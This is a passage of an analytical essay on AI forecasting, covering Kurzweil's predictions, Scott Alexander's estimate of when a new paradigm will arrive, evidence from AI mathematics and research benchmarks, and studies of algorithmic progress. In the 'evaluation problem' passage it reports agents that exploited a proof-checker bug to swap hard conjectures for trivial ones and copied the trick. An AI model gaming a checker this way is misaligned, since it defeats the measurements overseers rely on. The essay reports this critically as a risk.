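| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys the same power around 2023 | Far too early |
| Kurzweil, 2001: computers read and understand documents by the 2010s | Roughly right |
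| Kurzweil, 2001: three-dimensional circuits replace flat chips after 2019 | Stacked memory is common, but most processors are still flat |
| Kurzweil, 1999: life expectancy exceeds 100 by 2019 | Wrong; it was about 79 in the United States |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: smarter software first requires an understanding of human cognition | AI has advanced very far without it |
| Modis, 2012: transistors per processor rise less than eightfold before levelling off | Wrong; they had risen about 30-fold by 2023 |
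| Modis, 2012: internet use outside the US and EU levels off for a time at 33 per cent | Wrong; about two-thirds of the world was online by 2024 |
| Modis, 2012: exponential change would put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century | It didn't happen, as he expected |
| Nordmann, 2008: brain interfaces won't match speech by 2020 | Right; the best reached about half the speed of conversation in 2023 |

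Kurzweil did best on computing and worst on the human body, which fits Nordmann's complaint about borrowed growth rates. Even in computing, he expected too much acceleration. The formula he fitted to his chart implies that computing power per dollar would rise about 2.4-million-fold between 2001 and 2023. If it had grown 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues report for the past six decades, it would have risen about 7,500-fold. If the slower rate continues, $1,000 will buy his estimate of a brain's computing power in about 2039, 16 years later than his formula implies.

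The successor Kurzweil expected is also late. Engineers have used integrated circuits for more than sixty years, longer than any of the four earlier paradigms lasted in his account. Computing kept improving mostly because companies refined the integrated circuit and built chips that do many calculations at once. Extrapolating the trend therefore worked, but this provides no new evidence that paradigms arrive on schedule, because no new one arrived.

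Both sides of the 2011 exchange expected brain science to matter more than it has. Allen and Greaves thought AI would be stuck without it, while Kurzweil expected engineers to speed AI up by working out the brain's methods. Instead, researchers made large neural networks work with little understanding of either brains or the networks themselves. Brain interfaces improved in a similar way, as networks learned to turn brain signals into words even though scientists still can't explain in detail how the brain produces words. Allen and Greaves were right that breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but these came sooner than they expected.

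### Alexander's estimate

In May 2026 Scott Alexander made a simpler version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten, using only the ages of past advances instead of a fitted curve. The transformer was then nine years old and modern deep learning was 16. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, and so expects an advance as big as the transformer in nine more years and one as big as deep learning in 16. He gives the first a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, and the second the same chance within five.

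He states these figures without deriving them, but the derivation is short. Let a be the paradigm's age today and T the total time from its arrival to its successor's. Nobody knows T. Assume that today is a random moment in that period, so the fraction already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within the next t years if T is no more than a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The probability is therefore

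P = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

For the transformer, a is 9, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 9/18, or 50 per cent, within nine. For deep learning, a is 16, and the chance reaches 25 per cent after five years and four months. The distribution has a very long tail, with a 10 per cent chance that nobody will replace the transformer for another 81 years.

Alexander argues against people who say that AI needs a new paradigm and so must be far away. If they mean one advance as big as the transformer, he thinks they should give it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029, which is about when many believers in language models expect AGI. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a new paradigm won't arrive in their lifetime. He suspects that the wait will be shorter than this estimate implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously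 and AI is beginning to help them.

The only information about AI in the formula is one date, so it would give the same answer for any other nine-year-old technology. It also gives odd results when applied repeatedly. In 2026 the median date for the transformer's successor is 2035. If nobody has found one by 2027, the median moves to 2037, and each further year of waiting adds another two years. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the formula would have given an 89 per cent chance of a successor by 2026. It would have done better with integrated circuits. They were about 43 years old in 2001, which gives only a 30 per cent chance of a successor by 2019, the year by which Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end.

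The result depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first chatbots tuned with human feedback, in 2022, gives a 25 per cent chance of a successor within 16 months. Counting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 gives the same chance within about 20 years. Alexander would say that the right date depends on how far back AI took a wrong turn, which is why he drew his tree of common ancestors. But people who disagree about what AI is missing will also disagree about where it took that turn, and the formula doesn't determine which starting date is right.

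Alexander's own landmarks don't look evenly spaced either. He argues that the time between advances stays about constant because a growing number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of discoveries. But the multi-layer perceptron came 43 years before modern deep learning, which came only seven years before the transformer. Recent advances may look closer together because they are smaller, or because we remember more of them.

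The formula estimates when the next big advance will come, but that advance may not supply the ability that sceptics say is missing. For example, a network that replaces the transformer in 2028 could cost a tenth as much to run but be no better at original research.

### If two advances are missing

Sceptics who think AI lacks both continual learning and a usable model of the world may be waiting for more than one breakthrough. Suppose AI needs two advances as big as the transformer, and researchers can't start on the second until they have the first. If both waits follow the distribution above, the chance that they fit into t years is

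∫₀ᵗ [a/(a + x)²] · [(t − x)/(a + t − x)] dx

The first bracket is the probability density of the first advance arriving after x years. The second is the chance that the other advance arrives in the time left. If a is 9, the chance that both advances arrive within three years is 3.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single advance. Within nine years, it is 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single advance. The median wait for both is about 28 years.

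It is a guess that the second wait has the same distribution as the first. Alexander's rule can't supply a distribution for it, because a new paradigm has an age of zero, and the formula then gives a 100 per cent chance that its successor will arrive immediately. The two advances might also be independent, so different laboratories could work on them at the same time. The chance of having both within three years would then be 25 per cent of 25 per cent, or about 6 per cent, and within nine years it would be 50 per cent of 50 per cent, or 25 per cent. Alexander's conclusion that a sceptic should expect AGI almost as soon as a believer does holds only if one advance is enough.

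### Starting where the old method stopped

Alexander thinks developers could turn a new paradigm into a powerful AI faster than they did with the transformer. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now built the data centres, so a company that discovered a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it as much computing power as it needed. If language models stopped improving, he expects that there would be a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the alternatives they already knew about, and that progress would then resume from where it had stopped.

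The history of the transformer partly supports the view that new technologies will arrive on schedule. Its designers trained it on eight graphics processors for a few days and beat the best existing translation systems, so it didn't have to repeat the slow progress of the networks it replaced. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning spread even faster, and several companies had their own versions within months of the first. But developers added that training to models they had already pretrained. If a new method replaced pretraining, developers could still use their existing buildings, electricity supply and engineers, but they might not be able to use anything the old models had learned.

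Today's AI chips might not suit a new technology. They are best at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. JEPA could use them without much trouble, because its existing versions are built from transformers. A network of spiking neurons, in which units send occasional pulses instead of constantly updating numbers, might leave most of a chip idle. Its developers could still use the chips, but they would get much less computing power from a data centre than its size suggests.

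Developers would also have to learn how to scale the new method. They can commit a hundred thousand chips to a language model because they have learned from years of smaller runs how to divide the computation between a larger network and more data. They would have to repeat some of those experiments for an unfamiliar design, though much faster than in 2020 because each one would use a smaller share of the available chips. Learning to scale an agent that learns from its own experience might take longer, because more chips wouldn't speed up slow real-world results.

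"A few months" is therefore reasonable for a method that researchers have already tested at a moderate size and that runs well on current chips. It is too short for one that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't include the time needed to find the method. Alexander also says that leading laboratories won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If he is right, these laboratories may not search seriously until progress stalls, and the nine-year wait he counts from 2026 could start later. Smaller companies such as LeCun's AMI Labs and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence are already searching, but with far fewer chips.

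## The view that existing AI will invent what is missing

AI might take over the search for new methods from people. If existing methods produce a good enough AI researcher, it could invent whatever those methods lack, such as a way to keep learning without forgetting. Someone who holds this view can agree with sceptics that a singularity requires new technologies, and with believers in scaling that people don't have to invent them.

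### Extendible methods

Chalmers came close to this argument in 2010. His second premise was that AI as intelligent as an average person would soon lead to AI more intelligent than anyone. He defended it by arguing that people will probably create the first human-level AI by an "extendible" method, which he defined as one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

Some methods of producing intelligence don't produce greater intelligence when they are improved. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that improving ordinary reproduction wouldn't make those children more intelligent, though genetic engineering might. Brain emulation may have the same limitation. Once an emulation behaves like the person whose brain it copies, a more exact copy will resemble that person more closely but won't be more intelligent.

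He expects programming and machine learning to be extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, probably including an AI written by hand. If developers build AI with machine learning, they can look for a better learning algorithm or extend the learning process.

Chalmers is asking what happens after a method has reached human level. Machine learning produced today's AI, but a method can improve for years and still stall before that point. He admits that the history of AI is full of people who pioneered a method, made optimistic predictions for it and were disappointed.

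He also considers what would happen if the first AI came from a method that can't be extended. Emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, could help people find a method that can. Language models might do the same. If they levelled off at about the ability of a good researcher, a company could use a million copies to develop their replacement.

This works only if existing methods produce AI that can make conceptual advances in AI research before those methods level off. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that on a scale of research ability, inventing the missing method takes 70 points and starting an intelligence explosion takes 100. If existing methods level off at 120, the missing method isn't needed. If they level off at 80, AI can invent it and use it to go further. If they level off at 60, people will have to invent it themselves.

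Chalmers thinks an AI with 70 points could be far less intelligent overall than a person. But he adds that people are the clearest example of something that can design systems more capable than itself, and that less intelligent systems may be unable to do this.

AI that falls short of 70 points could still shorten the wait for a new paradigm, though people would have to make the conceptual leap. Genewein and colleagues expect that even systems less capable than AGI may speed up the search. If AI made the search three times as fast, the chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years would rise from 25 to 50 per cent under Alexander's formula.

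### Who did what in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can have new ideas comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

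Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The new proof replaces this technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits the chain to Alpöge and its required length to Claude. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the chain. Alpöge's own statement, quoted at length in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), fits the second account better. He writes that he had the two of them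 combining two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided them to the right analogous situation, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, which suggests that the ideas in them were not his.

Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He chose the problem, the proof to imitate and the place to try it, and Claude seems to have supplied much of what was new after that. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone.

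Claude had worked with less guidance in August. Staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased research version to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It failed, but it turned to a related question and raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. TechSpot reports that the work involved 60 copies of Claude and 650 failed ideas. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the original request. Its mathematicians Alpöge and Ralph Furman then examined the argument, and another employee worked with Claude to formalize it in Lean.

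James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Andrew Sutherland of MIT said the result showed that AI could do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The result is better evidence for the invention argument than the more famous proof in November, because choosing an answerable question is a large part of research and nobody chose this one for Claude.

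AI has also overturned what experts believed about algorithms. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two human authors simplified and strengthened it. The first assumption, the 3SUM hypothesis, concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The second was the same kind of claim about finding the shortest routes between every pair of n places, where the exponent was 3. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the change saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring any extra work the new method needs, but many other results relied on the assumption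 that the exponents could not be lowered at all.

OpenAI released 706 of the year's results at once in October, a month after its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. In July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He credits the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that anyone can check that the answer is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. Claude has also translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person, such as which theorem to finish soon. This is better evidence that Claude can sustain a long task than that it can produce new ideas, since people had found the proof in the 1990s.

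People supplied nearly all the questions and had been working on most of them for decades. But the answers were not in the models' training data, so AI trained on human writing can do more than repeat what people already know. It is harder to judge from mathematics alone whether such AI can invent a better kind of AI.

### How good AI is at AI research

Language models have already found useful algorithms. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a model proposes changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the ones that help. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is what AI chips spend most of their time doing. People wrote the tests, and faster multiplication doesn't give a model any new ability, so this is an improvement to existing methods.

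*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to invention by giving AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent did the programming each time. The study also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, needing about 43 per cent as much computation for its experiments.

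The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model then was only about a quarter as efficient as the leading experts. The improvement matters because experiments use much of the computation needed for AI research. But people chose the eight tasks, and an AI that is good at investigating a question may not be good at choosing which questions to investigate.

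AI agents have also devised research methods that beat human ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set agents at Anthropic to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People supplied the problems and a way to measure each one, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. Nobody has yet shown that the same methods would work on the largest models.

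AI does much worse when it has to judge an idea without trying it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model picks the better proposal in each pair and is scored on how often it agrees with human experts. The best model agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would match the experts on 46 pairs on average, and on at least 55 pairs, about 60 per cent, roughly one time in 25. With several models tested, the chance that at least one would score this high by luck is greater, so the best score is barely distinguishable from luck.

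Newer models have not improved on that. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. That same autumn, TasteVal found that models outperformed experts.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would sometimes disagree with them. But it would probably not disagree half the time unless the experts' opinions were worthless. It is more likely that the two tests measure different abilities. In TasteVal, a model that picks a poor experiment sees the poor result and can choose a better one, whereas in TASTE it gets no results.

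This gap is a problem for the invention argument, though perhaps not a fatal one. Someone looking for a replacement for the transformer can think of thousands of proposals but can test only a few properly. An AI with poor judgement about untested ideas would waste much of its computation, but it could make up for this if each test required little enough computation.

### Solving problems and creating concepts

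Some sceptics think no amount of testing would be enough. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of this scepticism, which holds that current architectures can't reach AGI or invent the architectures that would. On this view, inventing world models or a good way to combine neural networks with symbols takes creative leaps that current systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make those leaps first. If this is right, existing methods will level off before they can invent what is missing.

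Sarma and colleagues reported this view early in 2026, before most of the results described above. The view is harder to defend now, and "reliably" may be too strict a standard. Claude was far from reliable in August, when 650 of its ideas failed, but the failures did little harm because Claude could detect them.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn from human writing, which describes the world using concepts people have already formed, such as force and causality. The models are excellent at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but they may lack any way to form new ones from raw data, as people did over thousands of years.

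The DeepMind researchers imagine training a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but with nothing more advanced than the science before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person of that period could have done it either. More than two centuries separate Newton's *Principia* from general relativity, during which thousands of people did experiments and built on one another's work. A fairer comparison would give a million copies of the model their own laboratories and a few centuries of thinking time. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this reply, since they suggest that large groups of AIs might go far beyond AGI even if the barrier keeps each AI near human level.

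If the barrier is real, they expect it to slow progress to the pace of experimental science, because new concepts have to be tested in the physical world and chemical reactions take time. That would limit work on better chips more than work on better learning algorithms. "Attention", the main concept behind the transformer, came from people trying to improve translation software, and they could test it entirely on computers.

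The mathematician Terence Tao gave sceptics a more specific test in March 2026, when he discussed the Riemann hypothesis with Dwarkesh Patel. He said mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it will require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Eight months later, Alpöge and Claude had solved it.

If Tao was right, the proof must contain one or the other, but a new connection would be weaker evidence of invention, because it recombines existing concepts, which the abstraction barrier allows. Alpöge's description of combining two quite different ideas sounds more like a connection. Williams says the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere in mathematics. That may change soon, because Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, as the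 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

Experts have been poor at predicting where AI would get stuck. In October, Tao guessed that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Forecasters with good records thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

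Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has a better record of prediction. Patel once asked him whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, could do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly predicted that the medal would be just another benchmark. When they spoke again in 2026, in an interview published as *Grant Sanderson*, they distinguished the proofs AI was finding from the great conceptual breakthroughs of the past, whose value can take a century to become clear.

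AI has solved much harder problems since then, but this distinction still holds. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, and mathematicians knew what would count as a solution. Nobody could have stated the problem that the concept of a group or a limit solves until someone had the concept. It is also too early to know whether any of this year's proofs introduced a concept that mathematicians will keep using, because they need years to find that out even about one another's work.

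### Whether mathematics predicts AI research

Mathematics is unusually well suited to an inventor who produces many ideas but judges them poorly, because a computer can check a proof quickly and with near certainty. How well the results of 2026 predict progress in AI research therefore depends on how quickly and reliably a researcher can tell whether a new idea about AI is good.

In the natural sciences, this can take a very long time. Tao told Patel how Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion. Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre and given the planets circular orbits, and Kepler at first believed that the sizes of those orbits matched the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. He was wrong about the solids, and Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the older Earth-centred one. Patel concludes in *Terence Tao* that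 good theories survive such periods through judgement that scientists can't put into words, let alone turn into a training signal.

Some ideas in AI research have shown their worth quickly, and others have taken decades. The transformer did so after a few days of training on eight processors, so an AI that tried thousands of network designs at that scale could have noticed it. Neural networks, like Copernicus's theory, were slower to succeed. They took decades because they needed far more data and computing power, and for much of that time other methods worked better. An AI doing research in 1990, rewarded for whatever performed best that year, would probably have given up on them.

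The abilities that sceptics say AI lacks also differ in how easy they are to test. To test a method for continual learning, a researcher can teach a model something new and check whether it still has its old skills, which takes hours or days. Learning more from less data is just as easy to measure. A researcher's sense of which problems are worth years of work is much harder to test. If AI lacks only the first two abilities, mathematics is a reasonable guide to how soon AI could invent them, but it is a much weaker guide if AI also lacks the third.

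Even quick tests can be expensive. In August, Claude could discard its 650 bad ideas for little more than the cost of thinking about them, but if each had needed a $1 million training run, the failures would have cost $650 million. A researcher with Opus 5.5's efficiency advantage over the experts in TasteVal would cut that to about $280 million. Results from small experiments may not hold in large ones, so the best candidates would also need bigger runs.

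Genewein and colleagues also worry about what they call the evaluation problem. A search that improves AI needs fast, detailed measurements of general ability, and nobody knows how to make them for systems that are better than people. If the measurements are poor, the search will produce systems that score well without being any better. In an experiment they describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others quickly copied it, though some objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. If agents can cheat on a test in mathematics, where checking is most reliable, they will have many more chances to cheat on a test of general intelligence.

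AI research has more in common with mathematics than most work does. Much of it consists of writing programs and improving measurable quantities, which requires no wet laboratory or clinical trials. Williams thinks that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation used to make models more capable, so the breakthrough may be an early sign of faster progress in AI. But he also thinks the ability may hardly extend beyond abstract fields, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

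### Patel's change of mind

This comparison with mathematics persuaded Dwarkesh Patel, previously one of the better-known doubters. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research will then make so much progress in a single year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

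He gives several reasons. He had watched AI progress in fields where a computer can check the answers and thought about what this implied for AI research. He had spent three months debating the question with people who disagreed with him. He also believes that AI is already speeding up AI development dramatically, and he cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. He published the essay on 13 November, a week before Alpöge released his proof, so the proof was not among his reasons.

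In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel stands by what he had argued for a year and a half: today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them much less useful at work. He says it is totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. His forecast therefore fits the invention argument better than the view that existing methods are enough. An AI that learns too poorly on the job to replace an accountant might still be able to do AI research, and that research could give its successors the ability to learn.

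That position is coherent, but it requires AI research to be easier for AI than much ordinary work. Research would have to depend mainly on the abilities TasteVal measures, where models already beat the experts, and much less on the judgement TASTE measures, where they do little better than chance.

Christiano, who makes the same comparison with mathematics, thinks much faster gains in AI's abilities are likely within a year or two. Others are less sure. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent. They agreed that the gap was not very large and that the world needs a plan in either case. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

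## How much past AI progress came from new ideas

People who disagree about what AI still needs often also disagree about what drove its past progress. If AI improved mainly because companies trained larger models on more data, extending that trend is a reasonable way to predict what comes next. If it improved because of occasional inventions like the transformer, progress may stall until the next one. Researchers have tried to settle this by measuring how much computation new ideas have saved.

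### Measuring ideas in computation

The simplest method is to compare how much computation it took to reach the same performance in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, developers could match its performance with one forty-fourth of the computation, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown credited several changes, including shortcuts that let signals skip layers and automated searches for better designs.

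Language models are harder to compare, because developers rarely train a new model just to match an old one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or newspaper articles. In simplified form, it is

L = A / (N e^(aT))^α + B / (D e^(bT))^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights in the network, D is the amount of training data and T is the date in years. The other letters are constants. The constants a and b would be zero if only scale mattered, because two models with the same N and D would then have the same error whatever their dates. If ideas mattered too, a newer model would have the same error as an older one that was larger and trained on more data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the computation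 needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Over the same period, developers increased the computation they used about a millionfold. Measured in factors of ten, this increase in scale supplied about 58 per cent of the combined gain. A second method, which averages over the possible orders in which the improvements could have come, attributed 60 to 95 per cent to scale. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, which is roughly a fifth of the gain from ideas when measured in factors of ten.

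These figures are less reliable than they look. Newer models were usually also bigger, so the formula can easily attribute gains from size to the date. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's authors, says that the estimated rate of progress could be up to nine times slower without this assumption, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

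A later study measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then related ability, S, to the number of operations used in training, F:

S = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability increases with extra computation, and b is how good the methods are. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their ability come from scale. The average value of k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same ability a year later with about one-sixth of the computation, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

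Estimates based on one Llama family at a time range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving each year. The less extra computation seems to improve ability, the more of the improvement the formula attributes to ideas. The central estimate still attributes a larger share to ideas than the earlier study did. Leading models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, and ideas alone would have produced about 0.3, or slightly more than half.

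Epoch AI's informal best guess is even higher, at tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them don't look large enough to explain such a gain.

### Gains that grow with scale

Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many accumulated incremental changes, and only a small part to breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks with and without various improvements. Most of the changes saved less than half the computation on their own, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted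 a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but all the changes together reduced computation only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues added other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested themselves, but the total was still less than a hundredfold, far short of 22,000. They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at fairly poor performance to 29-fold at better performance. If it kept growing at that rate, the switch to the first large transformers would have given a 352-fold gain at 2023 computing budgets.

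A better rule for dividing computation between the network and its data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied by the transformer's contribution, these give a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better rule account for 88 per cent of that gain.

The rule for dividing computation between network size and training data shows how a gain can depend on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation for a larger network. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the network and the data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla.

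Suppose the two rules agree at some small budget. Under the old rule, the network grows as the budget to the power 0.73 and the data as the budget to the power 0.27. Under the new rule, both grow as the square root of the budget. Suppose also that the avoidable part of the error is ½n^(−0.3) + ½d^(−0.3), where n and d are how many times larger the network and the data are than at the small budget. The exponent of 0.3 is a round number chosen for the example.

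| Budget | Growth of network and data, old rule | Growth of network and data, new rule | Avoidable error, old rule | Avoidable error, new rule | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 10 | 5.4 and 1.9 | 3.2 and 3.2 | 0.717 | 0.708 | 1.09-fold |
| 10,000 | 832 and 12 | 100 and 100 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 3.5-fold |

In the last row, the new rule could match the old rule's error of 0.304 with a budget of about 2,800 instead of 10,000, so the old rule used 3.5 times as much computation as the new one would need. A company at that scale would count the new rule as a major algorithmic advance. A university group with a budget of 10 would save about 8 per cent and might not notice. If the group's budget later rose to 10,000, its gain from the rule would rise from 1.09-fold to 3.5-fold without any further new ideas.

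Something similar may explain how researchers can find both smooth progress and a few dominant inventions in the same history. In the 2024 study's formula, the transformer has a nearly constant advantage over older networks. If that advantage actually grew as developers trained larger models, most of the growth would appear in the formula as progress over time, which would look like a steady supply of new ideas.

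Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep training the same kind of transformer with budgets that grow about fourfold a year, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an earlier transformer. A smooth efficiency curve is therefore poor evidence that researchers will keep having new ideas at the same rate, because part of the curve may come from spending more on old ones.

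Small improvements could still have been essential. Some save no computation in a small network but stop a very large training run from breaking down. They would look worthless in tests on small networks, but nobody could have got the transformer's full advantage at large scale without them. Hundreds of these small fixes may have made that scale possible, even if a few inventions determined how much there was to gain from it.

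The 88 per cent figure also depends on a long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the results extended the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's 22,000, so it leaves some of the gains unaccounted for.

Some of those could be small improvements that nobody tested. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues from the findings that a couple of changes mattered far more than the rest. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many methods in recent Chinese models that the experiments left out, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a new way of adjusting the weights. The transformer was probably the largest single advance of the period, but its share of the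 progress is very uncertain.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, because either a better algorithm or better text can help a model learn more from the same amount of text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separately measured the effects of newer training data and newer recipes for building and training models. They trained models using different combinations of published recipes and public training text from 2019 to 2025, then gave them ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 operations of training, switching from 2019 to 2025 data was worth a 12-fold increase in computation, and switching recipes was worth a 3.7-fold increase. Changing both was worth about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

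The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection was far larger, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains came from data, though he thought real changes to algorithms had recently started to matter more.

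A company can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training computation. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

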